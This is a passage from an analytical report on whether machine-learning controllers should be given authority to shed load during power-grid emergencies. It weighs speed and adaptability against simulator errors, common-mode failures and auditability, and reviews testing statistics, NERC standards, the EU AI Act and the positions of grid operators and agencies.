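Supporters can argue that people cannot act within seconds and that fixed relay settings fail in disturbances they were not designed for. A learned controller might adapt to such a disturbance and keep the power on for customers who would otherwise lose it.

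Past events strongly support the point about speed. In western Europe in 2006, the frequency fell close to 49 Hz about eight seconds after the grid split. In April 2025, the Iberian grid collapsed within 30 seconds of its first large trip. New kinds of load may make such events more common. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026), a law firm's account of guidance NERC issued in May, reports that large loads have dropped or oscillated within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond.

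Operators had much longer to act in other events. The frequency in Texas took 19 minutes to fall in February 2021, and FirstEnergy, in Ohio, had 24 minutes in 2003 between losing its third major line and the Sammis-Star trip. Better advice to operators might have been enough in Ohio. Relays can already act when there are only seconds, so the need for speed justifies automation but not necessarily a learned controller.

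Fixed schemes have also failed outside their design range. The San Diego island was 50% short of power in 2011, twice the shortage that NERC requires planners to cover, and Iberia's load-shedding relays could not lower the voltage in April 2025. In northern India in 2012 and western Türkiye in 2015, the shortages were within the design range, but the relays disconnected much less load than planned. A learned controller connected to the same feeders would have had the same problem.

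Engineers can often extend a fixed scheme instead of replacing it. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight other government agencies, advises infrastructure companies to check first whether an established technology meets the need. In Spain, ordinary voltage relays could have connected the idle shunt reactors. Generator settings are improving too. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026) gives 1 October 2026 as the effective date of NERC's ride-through standard for wind, solar and battery plants.

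In a very fast collapse, a learned controller could act before the frequency reaches a relay's threshold, but a remedial action scheme that cuts load as soon as an import link opens would be just as fast and much simpler. If a region loses imports worth half its load, the frequency can fall from 50 to 47.5 Hz in 0.4 seconds. A relay and its breaker need about 0.15 seconds, which leaves a quarter of a second to measure and decide, and that might be enough.

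The evidence that a learned controller would adapt comes from simulations, in which some controllers restored stability faster or with less load shedding than the rules they were compared with. Real events do show where adapting could help. If the generation lost during load shedding in Great Britain in 2019 was on the feeders that relays opened, a controller with flow measurements for each feeder could have relieved the grid as much while disconnecting far fewer customers. However, a model that selected the feeders an hour earlier could have achieved most of this reduction without authority to act during the emergency.

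A controller that adapts to the state of a whole grid also needs communication, which load-shedding relays work without. If it relies on measurements from hundreds of places, it may lose some of them in the same storm that damages the lines.

### The argument against it

Many past failures involved conditions that planners had not modelled. South Australia's wind farms had a limit on voltage dips that AEMO didn't know about, and the owner of the San Onofre scheme had not studied its effect on San Diego. Texas in 2021 is a weaker example, because ERCOT's own rules contained both settings that let generators' timers run without triggering most load-shedding relays.

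In Ontario in 1965 and Türkiye in 2015, the trouble started with a relay setting that engineers had chosen but operating staff did not know about. Supporters of learned control could fairly argue that these were failures of record-keeping, and that engineers could include the settings in a controller's training if every owner supplied accurate ones. But accurate settings would help the designers of fixed schemes just as much.

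A related objection is that a learned controller inherits its simulator's errors and omissions, such as the inaccurate power plant data in Brazil's grid model before the 2023 blackout. Engineers use simulators to design fixed schemes too, but those schemes depend on them less. Frequency falls when generation is short, so a relay set at 49.0 Hz responds to a real shortage even if engineers misjudged its size. A learned controller may instead rely on a pattern that exists only in the simulator. Varying the inertia and load during training protects against wrong numbers, but it does not add a mechanism the simulator lacks, such as the limit on voltage dips in South Australia. This argument for relays does not apply when something other than frequency fails first, as in Iberia in 2025.

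Using one model in many areas also creates a risk that all the controllers will fail at once. Suppose a grid has 20 areas, and each area's controller has a 5% chance of making a harmful error in a severe disturbance. On average, one controller makes a harmful error per disturbance. If the errors are independent, five or more controllers make them together in only about one disturbance in 400. If all the controllers use the same model and the same conditions cause errors in every area, all 20 fail together in one disturbance in 20.

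Fixed equipment has already failed in this way. Small generators across western Europe disconnected at similar frequencies in 2006, and data centres in Virginia disconnected together in 2024 and 2026. In Iberia in July 2021, errors partly offset each other, because Spain's first load-shedding step cut about half its planned load while Portugal's cut more than planned.

Companies could reduce the risk by buying controllers from different suppliers, although models trained on the same faulty simulator could still make the same mistake. A supplier could correct a shared fault everywhere at once, but it could also spread a bad update the same way, so companies would need to install updates in stages.

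The last objection is that a learned controller is harder to audit than a relay. Engineers can work out what a load-shedding relay will do at any frequency. The learned controller that Hu and colleagues tested in simulation took 187 numbers as input. Even if each had only two possible values, there would be about 2 × 10⁵⁶ combinations to check. According to CISA's guidance, it is an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for industrial control.

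A learned controller with fixed weights can be built to give the same output for the same input, so investigators with a complete log could rerun every decision exactly. After the 2025 blackout, Spanish investigators lacked accurate time stamps for some equipment and had no fault recordings from some plants. Relays are easy to audit but still go wrong, often because their settings are incorrect. Engineers who find a wrong relay setting know which number to change, but retraining a neural network to correct one response can alter many others.

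### Why a good field record cannot prove reliability

Suppose a controller has a probability p of failing in each major disturbance. If the disturbances are independent, the chance that it handles n of them without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with such a record, at 95% confidence, is the one that satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 30 major disturbances without a failure, the controller's true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. With one failure in 30, it could be as high as about 15%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 disturbances without a failure. Western North America typically has fewer than one serious event a year, so collecting that many there would take centuries.

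The real evidence would be even weaker, because the grid changes over the years and, strictly speaking, the count starts again each time engineers retrain the controller. Companies could collect evidence faster by combining records from many grids, but only if all those grids used the same controller, which would increase the risk of the same failure on many grids.

Field experience hasn't proved that fixed load shedding is reliable to this standard either, since there are only a handful of well-documented rescues and several collapses. Engineers trust relays mainly because they can inspect the logic and feed test signals into each device. The case for trusting a learned controller has to depend far more on test statistics.

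### Simulation, replay and running without control

Simulation can supply the large numbers that field experience can't, but only for conditions that the simulator represents. The real failure rate is roughly

(1 − u) × s + u × r

where u is the share of real emergencies that involve behaviour missing from the simulator, r is the controller's failure rate in those emergencies, and s is its failure rate in the rest. After 300,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, s is probably below 0.001%. But if u is 10% and r is 50%, the controller still fails in 5% of real emergencies, and more simulation of the same kind will not lower that figure. These values of u and r are only illustrative, but undocumented settings and poor models appear in so many inquiries that u is unlikely to be tiny.

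Simulation is better at finding faults than at proving there are none, because one realistic failure is enough to justify redesigning the controller. CISA recommends testing in stages, first on dedicated test systems, then on realistic equipment outside live operation, and only then in service.

Replaying past disturbances tests a controller against real grid behaviour. Engineers can feed it the recorded measurements and see whether it recognizes the danger. However, the recording stops being valid once the controller acts differently from the original relays, because the grid would then have responded differently. To continue from that point, engineers need a simulation fitted to the event. ENTSO-E's simple model of the July 2021 disturbance closely matched the recorded frequency, so such simulations are possible for some events. Only a dozen or so events are well documented, and training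 a controller on all of them would leave none for a fair test.

A company can also run the controller on live measurements without connecting it to any breakers, and record what it would have done. This can expose missing data, slow calculations and needless actions. CISA advises companies to compare a system's false alarms with how often real events occur. When emergencies are rare, even a very low error rate can make most of a controller's emergency actions needless. A controller that makes one decision every second makes about 31.5 million a year. If it wrongly decides to cut load once in ten million decisions, it will do so about three times a year. With one real emergency a year, about three-quarters of its load cuts would be needless.

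The 3/n rule also applies to needless actions. A year without one shows only that the controller probably takes fewer than about three a year. Ten years without one would lower this bound to about 0.3 a year. Running the controller in ten similar regions for one year could provide the same evidence if their errors are independent.

Running a controller without letting it act cannot show how the grid would have responded to its actions. A company could test that with actions that are easy to reverse, such as switching a reactor or slightly changing a battery's output. Malik suggests counting how many of the controller's actions a shield blocks, which would be a useful measure for such a trial. If the shield blocks many, the controller has not learned to stay within the limits. The company could withdraw the controller's authority when the count rises. The trial would provide good evidence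 about voltage control but much less about cutting load in a frequency collapse.

### NERC's standards

NERC's requirements for load shedding and remedial action schemes set tests that a scheme has to pass. The requirements don't mention machine learning, but some of the tests would be much harder for a learned controller to pass than others.

NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* (PRC-006-5) requires frequency in simulated power shortages to stay within set limits for 60 seconds or until it settles between 59.3 and 60.7 Hz. Planners must include in the simulations generators that trip earlier than the standard's reference curve. Utilities must switch reactors, capacitors and lines automatically if the plan requires it to prevent overvoltage after load shedding. In principle, a learned controller could pass these tests if planners could model it accurately.

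Planners must reassess the design of a load-shedding scheme at least every five years. If an island forms and its frequency falls low enough to trigger load shedding, they have a year to assess how the scheme performed. If they find a deficiency, they must reassess the design within two years of the event. This schedule suits relays whose settings rarely change, but a controller retrained every month could change 60 times between routine assessments.

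The fixed schemes do change under these rules. WECC's *Underfrequency Load Shedding Corrective Action Plan* (2025) is an example from western North America. WECC (2026) also records a vote in March and April on the region's version of the standard.

The rules for remedial action schemes are probably a better model for learned controllers. NERC's standard PRC-012-2, *Remedial Action Schemes*, requires the owner of a new scheme to get approval from the reliability coordinator, the organization that oversees the wider grid. The coordinator has four months to review the design unless the two agree on another schedule. Each time the scheme operates, or fails to operate when expected, the owner normally has 120 days to help analyse whether it responded as designed, whether it solved the problem and whether it caused any harm.

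A scheme also has to be safe if it acts at the wrong time. Unless its potential impact is limited, the grid must remain stable, avoid a cascade, and stay within its voltage and equipment limits when one faulty component triggers the scheme by mistake. The San Onofre scheme would have failed this test, because a false operation could have blacked out San Diego on busy days.

Regulators could extend this test to any wrong decision by a learned controller. On a 60 Hz grid with 30,000 MW of load, needlessly cutting 300 MW of that load would raise the frequency by 0.3 to 0.6 Hz if governors did nothing, but they would normally correct most of the rise. Needlessly cutting 5,000 MW could trip many generators. A controller that can cut only 300 MW is therefore much easier to approve, although it can't stop a large collapse alone.

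Retraining would probably require a new review, because the standard treats a change to a scheme's logic as a functional modification unless it corrects an existing error. Changing only the level at which a scheme acts does not count as a functional modification. In one of NERC's examples, an owner raises a load-shedding trigger from 1,000 to 1,100 amps without a new approval. Once a coordinator had approved a learned model that chooses such levels, the model could perhaps change them every hour without further review. This exemption is risky, because the blackouts of 1965 in North America and 2015 in Türkiye each started with a single wrong setting. A sensible condition would be to approve a permitted range for each setting.

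NERC has been fairly positive about AI in general. Its *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, a response to a US Department of Energy request for information, focus on how AI could support reliability as the grid changes. This does not imply that NERC supports letting a learned controller act without approval in an emergency.

### European rules

The EU's emergency and restoration code, Regulation 2017/2196, has no special rules for learned controllers. Its load-shedding steps are mandatory, so a learned controller could not replace them. It could perhaps act before the first step or help assign feeders to each step.

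The EU AI Act adds obligations for high-risk systems, including safety components in the supply of electricity. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, such a component is high-risk only if the company using it is a designated critical entity under a separate EU directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one company and not at another.

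A safety component has to directly protect the infrastructure from risks of physical harm or property damage. A controller that opens breakers to stop a collapse would probably qualify. A model that only changes relay settings might qualify, because the draft also covers systems that control or supervise another system with a safety function.

The boundary is less clear for systems that only advise. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a set of draft examples, classifies software as high-risk if it detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it flags anomalies for an operator to check or warns a control room of a coming outage. A company could describe nearly the same product either way. The Commission argues that a false outage warning does not itself cause an outage, which is true unless an operator responds by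 disconnecting a line or customers.

The Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs and allow effective human oversight, but a person need not approve every action. It would not by itself prohibit a learned controller from acting without approval in an emergency.

These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, extended the deadlines when it entered into force on 27 July. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new date for high-risk systems of this kind as 2 December 2027.

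McCann FitzGerald adds that systems already in use by then stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that installed a learned controller in November 2027 might therefore avoid the obligations for years. That would depend largely on whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

### What grid operators, agencies and researchers want

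Grid operators mostly describe AI as help for their staff. ERCOT wants it to support faster decisions at critical moments. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes AI's potential as enormous but unlikely to be fully realized overnight, and lists five core needs for successful deployment. A working group of the engineers' association CIGRE finished a report in 2024 on how AI could help operators cope with too much data and unfamiliar situations.

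Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is paying for tools to manage grid operations, speed up connection studies and support operators in real time.

PNNL (2024), the US laboratory that did some of the early work on learned load shedding, looks forward to machine learning becoming a "trusted partner" for operators. Protection engineers are exploring narrower uses. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (IEEE PSRC) includes among its emerging applications detecting faults that draw little current and giving early warning of slow voltage instability. Both uses involve recognizing a condition, and a fixed rule could still decide the response.

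Malik is more hopeful about direct control but does not propose letting a learned controller act alone. Malik argues that a fixed layer around the controller should provide safety, because training penalties cannot guarantee that the controller will avoid a catastrophic action.

CISA takes the most cautious position, warning that AI "may not be reliable enough to independently make critical decisions" in industrial settings. It recommends limiting how much AI actively controls equipment without a person in the loop, and keeping conventional automation or manual control as a fallback. It also says language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions.

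Nobody can approve each action during a collapse that lasts a few seconds, so applying this advice strictly would keep learned controllers out of the fastest emergencies. A looser approach is for people to approve the actions and their limits in advance, as utilities already do for relays. CISA's guidance partly allows for this by suggesting safety thresholds and independent sensor readings as points where a person can intervene.

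Grid companies may also acquire learned components without deciding how much authority to give them. CISA reports that suppliers increasingly build AI into industrial devices, including models that predict a grid's frequency. It advises buyers to write contracts that require suppliers to disclose these features, and to keep the ability to switch them off.
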